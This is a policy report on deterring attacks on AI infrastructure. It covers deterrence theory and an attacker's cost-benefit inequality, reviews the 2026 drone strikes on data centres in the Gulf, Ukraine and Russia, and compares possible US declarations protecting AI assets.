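# Deterring attacks on AI infrastructure: declared policy, retaliation and redundancy

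## AI infrastructure and the logic of deterrence

AI infrastructure is the equipment and data needed to train and run AI systems: data centres, the chips inside them, power and cooling plant, network links, and stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It became a target in war in 2026, when Iran struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March and Ukraine struck sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in October. A government can try to prevent such attacks by shooting down missiles, or it can try to deter them by persuading the other side not to launch them. It can attempt deterrence by stating publicly what it would defend or which attacks it would respond to, by threatening to hit back, or by making preparations that limit what an attack would achieve.

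Strategists developed most deterrence theory in the 1950s and 1960s, with nuclear weapons and the defence of Western Europe in mind. Much of it also applies to data centres, but some of it applies poorly, largely because of the kinds of targets involved.

### What there is to attack

A large AI data centre is hard to hide and hard to replace at short notice. *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, a June 2026 Help Net Security article, describes sites at fixed, known addresses that draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity and large volumes of cooling water. A rack of AI chips uses 30 to 250 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling above 100 kilowatts, so operators cannot move the work into an older data centre without rebuilding it.

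A missile, drone or saboteur can destroy a data center's chips, but an attacker may achieve nearly as much by wrecking the cooling plant or the substation. Before the Gulf strikes, the closest precedent was an accidental fire at the French firm OVHcloud in 2021. The fire began with an equipment failure and knocked out about 3.6 million websites, according to *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025).

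Attackers can also sabotage the same equipment through its software. Rough recounts that in April 2024, hackers with ties to Ukraine's security service took down the Russian data centre OwenCloud and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. Intruders can also attack the controls for cooling and power, or insert corrupted examples into a model's training data. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of corrupted examples needed stayed nearly constant however large the training set was, so this form of sabotage takes few resources. Cyber sabotage also leaves less evidence of who was responsible than a missile strike does.

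An attacker can cut what a data centre depends on instead of attacking the data centre itself. Cables in the Baltic near Sweden were severed in 2023 and 2024. Russian and possibly Chinese ships were suspected of severing them by dragging their anchors, though ships also do this by accident. Repairs can be slow. They took 49 days after an earthquake broke undersea cables off Taiwan in 2006.

Theft of model weights differs from other attacks on AI infrastructure because the thief gains a copy of the model while the owner's copy stays intact. In a rough precedent, North Korean hackers broke into a South Korean data centre in 2016 and took about 235 gigabytes of classified files. The defence ministry had gathered more than a thousand military computer systems there. Keeping spare copies of a model protects its owner against a fire or a bomb, but gives thieves more places to steal it from.

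*AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, models two rival countries that each build up their own computing power, electricity, water, data and skilled workforce, and can each degrade the other's. In this model, damaging a rival's data centres reduces its national power, which gives a state a motive to attack them. The paper assumes, without trying to prove, that AI becomes an instrument of national power, and its model does not yet include numbers. An attacker may also have a more modest aim, such as causing a few days of outages for a rival's banks and businesses.

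### Deterrence, defence and compellence

Lawrence Freedman, a scholar of war and strategy, writes that A deters B by convincing B that a particular step will bring B more harm than gain. He traces the idea, which predates nuclear weapons, to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought criminals calculated well enough for punishment to put them off and who proposed the word "determent".

Deterrence differs from defence, although the same equipment can serve both. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to bring the two ideas into one theory. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, quotes his distinction that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions while defence reduces the enemy's capability to do harm. An air-defence battery beside a data centre defends the site by shooting down an incoming drone, which it can do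 even if nobody knows it is there. It deters an attack only if the potential attacker learns of it and decides not to attack.

Freedman also credits Snyder with the distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens to harm the attacker after the attack, for example through sanctions or a strike on something it values. Denial makes the attack likely to fail or to achieve little, through air defences, thick walls or spare sites. Snyder conceded that nobody can draw an absolutely sharp line between the two, but Yamashita uses his early work to set out the practical differences. Punishment can hurt the attacker far more, but the attacker has reason to doubt that it will come, since whoever threatens it may fear retaliation in turn. Its severity is also hard to estimate. Denial hurts less, but the attacker can more or less count on meeting it.

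*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that rival powers restrain each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. It points out a weakness of deterrence by denial. Denial tends to be steadier and less likely to escalate than punishment, but it may be too weak unless it makes an attack almost certain to fail, because an attacker who values success highly enough will accept poor odds.

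The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterring an opponent from compelling one, for which he coined the word "compellence". A state that wants to deter sets up its threat and waits, indefinitely if the threat works, and the other side has to make the first move. Compelling requires the state to start something painful itself and continue until the other side gives way, so it has to set a deadline and say how much giving way is enough. "Go back" is a less clear demand than "stop where you are" because it leaves open how far.

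Schelling noted that getting an opponent to stop something already under way has some of the character of compellence. A government with no attacks on its soil can warn against striking its data centres and do nothing more. Once drones are arriving every week, the same warning becomes a demand that the attacker change course, and the government will probably have to act before anyone believes it.

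### Assurances, declarations and allies

A deterrent threat needs to come with assurance, a promise not to carry it out if the other side holds back. In Schelling's account, "One more step and I shoot" works because it implies a promise not to shoot if the person stops. In the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he writes that the pain has to appear to depend on the victim's own behaviour. Without assurance a threat can backfire, since an enemy who expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. The research firm NSI (2021) used this idea in a study of how American deterrence might fail. It looked for threats that arise because an adversary finds the costs and benefits of restraint unfavourable, as well as threats to the country's vital interests and survival.

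Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about which acts it would defend against or respond to, and how. It can be explicit or implied. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) gives an example of each: President Kennedy's 1961 budget message, which said that enough American forces would survive a first strike to inflict unacceptable losses in return, and a Secretary of State's announcement that the United States would "fight" for its "rights" in Berlin. A red line is an act that a government has publicly said it will respond to.

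Declaring a policy can make a state more likely to carry it out, even though declarations are easy to make. Schelling's example is Kennedy's address of October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. Schelling argued that even if Kennedy meant the passage as rhetoric, officials in that atmosphere would have read it as policy, so saying it made the response somewhat more likely. The statement was also useful because it settled in advance whom the United States would hold responsible, whoever launched the missile.

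Kennedy's promise covered other countries, which makes it a case of extended deterrence, or deterring attacks on allies or on assets outside one's own territory. This is harder than deterring attacks on the homeland, because a threat to defend the homeland is believable even when unstated, while a state has to work to convince others that it would fight for another place. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. A threat to defend an American company's data center in the Gulf faces the same difficulty.

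### A rule for the attacker's choice

All of these pieces fit into one inequality. An actor attacks if

pV + S > c + a·r·L

The left side is what the attacker stands to gain by going ahead. V is the value to the attacker of the damage it would do, p is the chance that the attack succeeds, and S is what the attacker expects to lose by holding back. The right side is what the attacker stands to lose by attacking. The term c covers the drones, crews and single-use secret access that the attacker expends whether or not the victim retaliates. Retaliation inflicts a further loss L, but only if the victim identifies the attacker (chance a) and then chooses to respond (chance r, as the attacker sees it).

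V measures what the damage is worth to the attacker, which may be much more or much less than the owner's repair bill. Redundancy, meaning spare capacity that keeps a service running when one site is lost, lowers V because the attacker gains less from the same physical damage.

Yamashita reproduces a Cold War formula by Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to hold when the chance of retaliation, multiplied by the attacker's costs and losses, exceeds the chance of no retaliation multiplied by its benefit. The formula treats retaliation as if it cancelled the attacker's gain. That makes sense for an invasion that the defender can repel, but retaliation doesn't restore a destroyed data centre, so the chance that the attack succeeds and the chance of retaliation need separate terms.

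As an invented example, suppose p = 0.8, V = 100, S = 0, c = 5, a = 0.9, r = 0.3 and L = 200. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 = 80, and the expected cost is 5 + (0.9 × 0.3 × 200) = 59. The gain exceeds the cost, so the attack goes ahead, even though retaliation, if it came, would inflict a loss twice the value the attacker places on the damage. The table matches each term with the policy tool that acts on it, and gives the value at which the expected gain would no longer exceed the expected cost if nothing else changed.

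| Term | Tool that acts on it | Value in the example | Value at which the attack stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success | Defence | 0.8 | 0.59 |
| V, value of the damage to the attacker | Redundancy | 100 | just under 74 |
| S, cost of holding back | Assurance | 0 | already at zero |
| c, cost of the attack | Defence | 5 | 26 |
| a, chance of being identified | Attribution | 0.9 | none: certainty is not enough |
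| r, believed chance of retaliation | Declarations | 0.3 | about 0.42 |
| L, loss from retaliation | Stronger retaliation | 200 | about 278 |

The attribution row shows that raising a to 1, so that the attacker is sure to be found out, surprisingly lifts the expected cost only to 65. Because a, r and L are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them limits the effect of the others. If the attacker is sure that no reply will come, r is zero, and better forensics or more destructive missiles make no difference. Denial does not depend on any of the three. Freedman similarly says that resilience can work against covert and deniable attacks without anyone knowing who is responsible, whereas punishment needs a culprit and a suitable sanction.

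In the base example, S is zero because the attacker loses nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that it expects to lose 30 by waiting, perhaps because it thinks a rival is using the data centre to prepare a strike on it. The left side rises to 110, and the believed chance of retaliation must reach about 0.58 to deter the attack, up from 0.42. Modest improvements can also deter an attack in combination. With S back at zero, cutting the chance of success to 0.7 and raising the believed chance of retaliation to 0.37 leaves a gain of 70 against a cost of about 72, so the attacker does not attack.

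### Where the rule gives out

The rule assumes a single attacker with one set of costs and benefits. The OwenCloud operation involved both a hacker group and a state security service, and a loss that would frighten the government may not matter to the group, or the reverse. The rule also assumes that the attacker weighs costs and benefits. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot work on a person who does not hear it, does not understand it or cannot control himself. MIRI's essay assumes only that the other side weighs costs and benefits at all, not that it is perfectly rational, but adds that fear, ambition, domestic politics, a particular leader's psychology or a sense that a crisis is coming anyway can undermine even that.

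Three of the seven conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's essay concern the red line and come before any question of force. It must be impossible to commit the unwanted act without crossing the line, and the deterring side must be able to see a crossing and tell the other side where the line is. The inequality assumes that all three conditions are met. Its most important quantities are also the attacker's beliefs, which outsiders can guess at but hardly measure. It is therefore useful for identifying what an argument depends on most, but much less useful for predicting an attack.

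The absence of an attack does not show whether deterrence worked. Freedman points out that the threat may have prevented an attack, the other side may never have intended one, or that side may have held back for unrelated reasons. About a month after its March strikes, Iran threatened a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates that is part of the Stargate project. Help Net Security reported in June that the threatened strike had not occurred, and any of those explanations would fit.

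## Attacks on data centres in 2026 and what followed them

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centres in 2026, in two wars already under way. These few cases are the first chance to compare deterrence theory with a series of real attacks. The useful questions about each attack are what anyone had declared beforehand, what the attacker wanted, what response followed, and whether the attacks then stopped, continued or spread.

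### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Slovenian newspaper article *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, published in Delo, calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data centre.

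A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, and accounts differ on whether Iran aimed at it. Delo says this is unclear. Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), apparently an Armenian translation of a Politico Europe report, counts all three sites among the data centres that have become targets in recent wars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* distinguishes between them, saying that the drones "struck" the two Emirati sites and "damaged" the one in Bahrain.

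AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Bank payments and ride-hailing apps failed in parts of the region, and some customers permanently lost data.

No government appears to have said publicly before 1 March how it would respond to an attack on a commercial data centre in the Gulf, so the strikes are not an example of a specific threat failing to deter an attack. If anything had protected these sites until then, it was American military power in general, which protected them much less once the United States was already at war with Iran.

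Iran's motive is harder to establish than the damage. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank, and an outlet affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) listed 29 technology targets. At the end of the month Iran named American firms as targets. These lists may have been retaliation for the Tehran strike, but the AWS attacks can't have been, because they came ten days before it. Iran may have attacked an American company's sites in Gulf states to make the war more expensive for the United States and its partners, but this is an inference from the choice of targets.

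Unlike a red line, a list of targets doesn't specify an act that the companies named could avoid, so they have to guess what, if anything, would get them removed. The lists were still credible, because Iran had already hit AWS.

Any military response to the AWS strikes is impossible to separate from the rest of the war, but the commercial response is easier to see. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insuring data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive, and that the plan for the Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran had threatened, is reportedly under review.

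### Russia's campaign against Ukrainian data centres

Accounts of when Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres differ by several months. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, saw Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications intensify from mid-September, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The Ukrainian columnist Danylchenko, in *Война "дата-центров"*, puts the start in late spring and counts 10 or 11 sites hit. Both may be right, because scattered attacks could have come before the systematic ones. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange told The Kyiv Independent, in *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*, that Russia had been taking the infrastructure out "systematically" since September.

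The best-documented strikes hit Kyiv in the last week of September. On the 23rd, an attack damaged a data centre housing an internet provider's equipment, disrupting internet access for about 100,000 households. Another strike that day destroyed the data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). This affected only about one in twenty of its customers because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

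Two days later a drone hit a Kyiv office building, killed four people and damaged a data centre inside, according to Antena 3's *Rusia a început să atace centrele de date și furnizorii de internet* (2026). The operator Datagroup also suffered damage that day but kept its services running from backup sites. A second attack on 26 September disabled the data centre of another operator, Cosmonova, and several television channels went off the air. Electronic displays at bus stops in Lutsk, about 400 kilometres away, also stopped working.

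Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry justified the attacks by saying that the data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!" Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry applied the phrase to Ukrainian soldiers, who had supposedly lost their internet connection.

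Others doubted that this was Russia's only motive. The Institute for the Study of War thought that the Kremlin, after setbacks on the battlefield, was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms", meaning other ways to make Ukraine give in. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia wanted to cut civilians off from warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Russia could have had all these motives, since the same networks carry military traffic, air-raid warnings and television. But it had a strong interest in stressing the military motive, which affects whether the strikes were lawful.

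Ukraine does not appear to have announced a specific penalty for attacks on data centres beforehand. Its first responses were defensive. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 25 September that the government had decided to protect data centres better. Some firms copied data from damaged servers to machines abroad, and the digital minister said that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. The prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, did not expect the attacks to stop and said that all infrastructure would remain at risk until the war ended.

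### Ukraine's October strikes

On 8 October drones hit a data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. A fire forced the company to suspend operations there. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) reports that no major Ukrainian drone attack on a Russian data centre had been confirmed before. The site stands in the grounds of a machine-tool plant whose customers include the Russian defence industry. It was unclear at first whether the drones were meant for the data centre or the plant, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

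Attacks over the following days removed most of that doubt. On 9 October drones completely disabled several modules of Yandex's data centre in the Kaluga region, and on 11 October an attack shut down its site in Vladimir. Fakty's *Удар по дата-центрах Яндекса зменшив кількість ботів у соцмережах* (2026) reports that at least 84 of Yandex's cloud services were then out of action, and that the monitoring group NetBlocks put its cloud traffic at 30 per cent of normal. Russians had trouble paying for things, ordering food and calling taxis.

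On 14 October, drones hit a data centre in the Saratov region that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia* reports the bank's statement that its operations were unaffected. The statement is credible because the Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction.

On 18 October drones struck a data centre of the social-media company VK outside St Petersburg, but the extent of the damage is disputed. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026) reports both VK's statement that services were running as usual and the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point's claim that the site was seriously damaged. NetBlocks measured VK's connectivity at 56 per cent of normal, but drones had also hit a nearby electrical substation, so the drop may not have come from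 damage to the data centre.

The evidence is weaker for 23 October, when a Ukrainian monitoring channel reported an attack on a Federal Tax Service data centre in the town of Gorodets. Local officials acknowledged only falling "drone debris", according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes town in Russia* (2026).

LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) says that six of the 12 large data centres run by Yandex, VK and Sberbank came under attack in October. The dated strikes on those three companies total five, so the sixth data centre may be the tax service's site, counted by mistake, or one hit in a less noticed strike. LB.ua expects repairs to take months because sanctions make chips slow and expensive to obtain, but Oleg Shakirov, a researcher quoted by Mitk.am, said that nobody really knew how large the damage was.

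Zelensky's claim that the strikes had thinned out pro-Kremlin bots on social media looks doubtful. Automated traffic from Yandex's network did collapse, but *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026) reports researchers' view that most of this traffic came from the programs Yandex uses to index websites for its search engine.

Ukraine's stated motive was reciprocity. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky said on the day of the Sasovo strike, adding that Russia was still hitting Ukrainian data centres (Hyatt, 2026). An unnamed senior official told Mitk.am's source that the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that they could do the same to them. According to the same report, the strikes were also meant to disrupt military planning and communications. By then Ukraine had been attacking refineries, ports and online retailers'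 warehouses for months, and the data centre strikes were part of that wider effort to damage the Russian economy. Only some of these aims require Russia to change its behaviour, so if Ukraine mainly wanted to do damage, the October strikes could succeed even if they did not deter Russia.

Russia's visible response to the October strikes was largely to look for more computing capacity. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for Russian information services in an emergency. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reports that companies were seeking backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and that nearly 90 per cent of Russia's cloud capacity was already occupied.

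### Did retaliation bring restraint?

If Ukraine's retaliation had restrained Russia, Russian strikes on data centres should have fallen off after 8 October and stayed low. There is some evidence that they did fall off. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article in a Russian technology outlet, lists seven communications sites that Russia hit in September and one data centre that it hit in early October. It lists no others until the night of 2 December, when drones struck a data centre in Dnipro. This apparent lull of about two months is the best starting point for an argument in favour of retaliation in kind.

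This is weak evidence, though. CNews mentions earlier strikes as background to the one in Dnipro and doesn't claim to list them all, so there may have been others in between. The lull, if there was one, may also have begun before Ukraine retaliated, since "early October" could mean a date before the 8th.

Russia may also have been busy with other targets. On the night of 16 October it attacked more than 15 Ukrainian energy facilities, according to Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg*. In the week after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire, Zelensky counted 76 attacks on energy, oil and gas, and almost 2,700 attack drones of all kinds. So Russia had not run out of drones or become more cautious in general.

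Ukraine's defensive measures could also explain any drop in Russian strikes. While Ukraine was retaliating, it was also moving equipment underground, and companies were moving data abroad. What the damage was worth to Russia (V) was therefore probably falling while the expected loss from retaliation was rising. Even a real drop in strikes wouldn't show which of the two had caused it.

In an interview later in October, reported in *Russian Federation has attacked our data centers many times*, Zelensky said that Ukraine's counterattacks hurt Russia more because Russian digital infrastructure was more centralised, but he did not himself claim that the attacks had stopped. LB.ua makes much the same claim about the damage.

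The Dnipro strike disproves the claim that retaliation ended the attacks, but retaliation could still have made them less frequent. Ukraine's own strikes may also have paused, since LB.ua's mid-November account and TechRadar's list both contain only October attacks. Each side may have quietly decided to leave the other's data centres alone for a while, but it is at least as plausible that both had found targets they thought more important.

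There is also reason to expect retaliation of this kind to work badly, because Russia's campaign was already under way and Ukraine had to make Russia stop, the harder task that Schelling called compellence. A promise to spare Russia's data centres if Russia spared Ukraine's would have helped. Zelensky came close when he said in the same interview that Ukraine responds "only after Russian attacks against us", but that covers Russian attacks of every sort, and those continued daily. A Russian commander could reasonably have concluded that Yandex would remain a target whatever Russia did to data centres in Kyiv. Shared restraint would need a narrower promise, which Ukraine might not want to make if hitting Russian data centres is worth more to it than protecting its own.

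Nine months of attacks have shown that drones can put a large data centre out of use and that a country under attack can reply in kind within weeks. They are much weaker evidence of how well deterrence works in general, because attacks that threats prevented don't appear in the news. All of these states were also already fighting. Retaliation adds little to what an enemy already suffers in a full-scale war, but it would be a drastic change for a country at peace. The failure of retaliation to stop Russia is therefore poor evidence that it would fail to deter, for example, a Chinese attack on a data centre in Virginia.

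### Iran's October warning and the question of spread

On 13 October, while Ukraine's strikes that month continued, Iran's security chief again threatened data centres. He warned that they and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. There is no evidence that events in Russia prompted his warning.

This warning was conditional and implied that the sites would be safe as long as the fighting stayed paused. Iran was in effect threatening the Gulf's data centres to deter an attack on itself. The pause also gave Iran a reason to hold its fire against all its targets, so it is hard to learn anything from a lack of attacks on those sites during that time.

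The March strikes may have encouraged the later ones, but this is uncertain. Delo writes that Iran opened a Pandora's box, while Danylchenko says Russia did. The order of events is consistent with imitation, but Russia and Ukraine could well have started attacking data centres without Iran's example. Cyprus Mail describes them attacking each other's economies all year, moving from energy facilities and refineries to ports, grain ships and warehouses before they reached data centres. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Stokel-Walker, expects 2026 to count as the year when drone strikes that destroy data centres became commonplace.

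### Cloud sites and AI sites

Most of the sites hit in 2026 were not built for AI. The AWS data centres in the Gulf served general cloud customers, and the Ukrainian sites carried internet traffic, websites and television. An attacker who wants to cut off a city's internet chooses different targets from one who wants to stop a rival from training a model, and different losses might deter each of them.

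Yandex comes closest to an exception. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex used to develop its AI model, YandexGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. After the strike, Yandex could not say whether the equipment was recoverable. The machines use American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace, so the Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further.

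It also expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia is far behind the leaders. Sberbank puts Russian developers six to nine months behind their American and Chinese counterparts, while a Kremlin-aligned university has estimated the gap at three to five years. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents one mid-October strike as a blow against Russian AI, but Ukraine's stated reasons were retaliation and military disruption. None of the strikes described here hit a facility built to train frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Stargate UAE, the largest AI project that Iran has threatened by name, was still being planned and built.

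## What a public declaration would say and how it would work

The United States has no clear public commitment to protect privately owned AI systems, and no government office is responsible for producing one, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a July agenda from the research institute RAND, the AI security company Irregular and others. Whoever wrote the commitment would have to decide which assets it covers and whose, which acts it applies to and by which actors, how much harm would trigger a response, and what that response would be.

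### The drafters' choices

Governments can't promise to defend every data centre. Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, count more than ten thousand worldwide but think much economic activity may come to depend on a few dozen very large campuses built for AI. A declaration could identify these campuses by their electricity use, since an ordinary data centre may need 20 megawatts and one training run could soon need a gigawatt. Drafters would still have to decide whether the promise covers the substation and the cables outside the fence. Model weights need separate wording because they are files with no fixed location.

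A declaration could cover American-owned assets wherever they are, such as Amazon's sites in the Gulf, or all assets on American soil, including a European firm's data centre in Virginia. Vogt and Kollars think that sites inside a large country already have some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. If they are right, a declaration would add the least protection to those sites, even though rivals would find it most credible there.

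Gekker and colleagues list four kinds of hostile act: theft of weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on suppliers, and coercion of people who work on AI. A declaration can apply to attacks by a state's own forces, by groups it directs, or by criminals it tolerates. President Biden took the broadest view after meeting President Putin in Geneva in June 2021. Fortune (2021) quotes him as saying that responsible countries need to act against criminals who launch ransomware attacks from their territory.

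At the same meeting Biden gave Putin a list of 16 infrastructure entities that were off limits. According to the political scientist Nye (2021), some critics thought the warning should have depended on how much damage an attack did, rather than on where or how it was done. He compared this to a noisy party, where neighbours don't tell the host to turn off all the music but may warn that they will call the police if the noise becomes intolerable. Rough also wants thresholds, to separate routine cyber intrusions from acts that would justify military force.

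One drawback of a threshold of harm is that an attacker who fully believes the threat may design an attack to fall just short of triggering it. Sagan (2000) makes this point in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, an article about deterring chemical and biological attacks. With data centres, it is also unclear what to measure. Deaths are a poor guide, because an attack can do enormous economic damage without killing anyone. The repair bill, the customers' losses and the value of a spoiled model could give very different figures for the harm.

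The last choice is the response, which could be anything from a diplomatic protest to a military strike. Drafters can specify it or leave it open.

### Two drafts and three cases

Two invented declarations show how much these choices matter. The first is specific:

> The United States will respond to any physical or cyber attack by a foreign state, or by a group it directs, on a data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts and is either on American soil or in an allied country and owned by an American company. If the attack kills anyone or does more than $100 million of damage, the United States will use military force against those responsible. If a state steals the weights of a frontier model, the United States will sanction every organisation that took part in the theft or uses the copy.

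The second is vague:

> The United States regards the infrastructure behind its leading AI companies as vital to its security. It will hold responsible any state that attacks, sabotages or steals from that infrastructure, and will respond at a time and in a manner of its choosing.

Suppose a state's drones hit the cooling plant of a large American-owned data centre in an allied country. Nobody dies and repairs cost $60 million, but the site is down for a month and its customers lose $300 million. Under the specific draft, the response depends on whether "damage" includes the customers' losses. If only repairs count, the attacker avoids the promised retaliation, and may have chosen the cooling plant for that reason. If the customers' losses also count, the United States has promised to go to war over damage to a cooling plant. The vague draft clearly covers the attack, but a strong protest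 would satisfy its wording, and the attacker may well expect nothing more.

In the second case, intruders corrupt a model's training data for several weeks, and the company finds out only after spending $150 million on computing for a model it has to throw away. The attack breaks no equipment, but the specific draft commits the United States to military force on the basis of a company's accounts, perhaps while engineers are still arguing over whether the training run failed on its own. A president would probably hesitate, and other states would then take the promise about drones less seriously. The vague draft works better here because it allows a quiet response.

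In the third case, the theft of weights, the specific draft is better. It sets a smaller penalty for theft, which destroys nothing, so a rival has more reason to believe the threat. It also punishes organisations that use the stolen copy, which reduces what the thief gains. The vague draft covers theft and bombing in one sentence. Gekker and colleagues report that foreign intelligence services are already targeting American AI, so thefts would probably come before any bombing. If they went unanswered, a rival could reasonably conclude that the warning about bombing was empty too.

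A single warning has covered very different acts before. In January 1991, before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, for terrorism, or for destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq did not use the weapons, but Sagan notes that it ordered terrorist attacks and set the oil fields on fire.

Combining the two drafts looks better than using either alone. The government could name the penalty for theft, because it would be willing to impose that penalty, and leave its response to physical attacks and sabotage unspecified.

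### The CSIS and RAND–Irregular proposals

After Iran's March strikes on the Amazon sites, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed a declaration closer to the vague draft. In CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, she points out that companies can move data but not data centres, and that they have no air defences or armies. She wants the United States to declare that it will view an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. She would not name the companies, so that the promise covers many of them without limiting the government's options. She also wants more intelligence sharing with the companies and possibly a government backstop for their insurance.

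Harding's proposal leaves the covered companies unnamed, but she wants the government to meet the first test of the policy with "decisive force". The attacker chooses that test, and it could be a small, deniable attack on the cooling plant of a company that may or may not count as critical. The government would then have to respond with force far out of proportion to the attack or let its new policy fail at once. Leaving the companies unnamed would help it avoid that choice only if it were willing to say, after the attack, that the company was not critical.

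Gekker and colleagues want a detailed, largely classified internal policy setting out how government departments should decide on a response. They also want a short public statement, derived from that policy but deliberately less specific. The responses they mention, chiefly economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, are milder than Harding's. They suggest that outside researchers begin by working out which responses are proportionate to which acts, what existing law permits, and how particular rivals would interpret different statements. This arrangement would let officials do most of their arguing before a crisis.

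The agenda rests on a small amount of expert opinion. It draws on five initial interviews and a later workshop in which 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated how hard each project would be. A national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance in the results, but it is listed as tenth in the heading of the agenda's section on it.

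That first place deserves little weight. The strategy's average score was 46.89, against 46.75 for the runner-up. Participants gave marks of 1 to 5, but a 4 counted for 10 points and a 5 for 100, so one participant moving from 4 to 5 would have raised an average by at least six points. Participants also disagreed more about deterrence than about the typical project. Deterrence scored only 0.18 on cost-effectiveness, while the top project, a library of security resources, scored 2.29. Individual experts wrote the detailed case for each priority afterwards, so the workshop did not test the arguments for a declaration.

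The agenda also discloses commercial interests. Irregular sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments, and two of the authors co-founded it and hold equity in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. These interests are mostly relevant to other recommendations, such as security standards and audits, and neither firm seems likely to profit much from a threat of sanctions.

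### What a declaration could add

The main argument for a public declaration is that rivals may currently expect to get away with stealing or sabotaging American AI assets. Gekker and colleagues say that a rival could reasonably judge the risk acceptable, because the United States has never said how it would respond. In terms of the attacker's rule, the perceived chance of retaliation (r) is too low.

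In the invented example from the start of the report, the attacker expected to gain 80 and lose 59, with r at 0.3. If a declaration raises r to 0.5, the expected loss becomes 5 + (0.9 × 0.5 × 200) = 95, which is more than the expected gain, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. But the attacker has to believe the declaration. If it is only half convinced and puts r at 0.4, the expected loss is 77 and the attack still goes ahead.

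A public declaration makes a threat more credible by making it more embarrassing for the leader to do nothing later. A rival may doubt the speech itself, since governments that are bluffing make the same ones. Sagan lists five things that make a threat credible: the interests at stake, the harm the enemy's counter-retaliation would do, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to reputation from failing to follow through. A rival can judge the first four without listening to any speech, and has good reason to discount what a speech claims about them. Only the fifth changes when a leader makes a threat.

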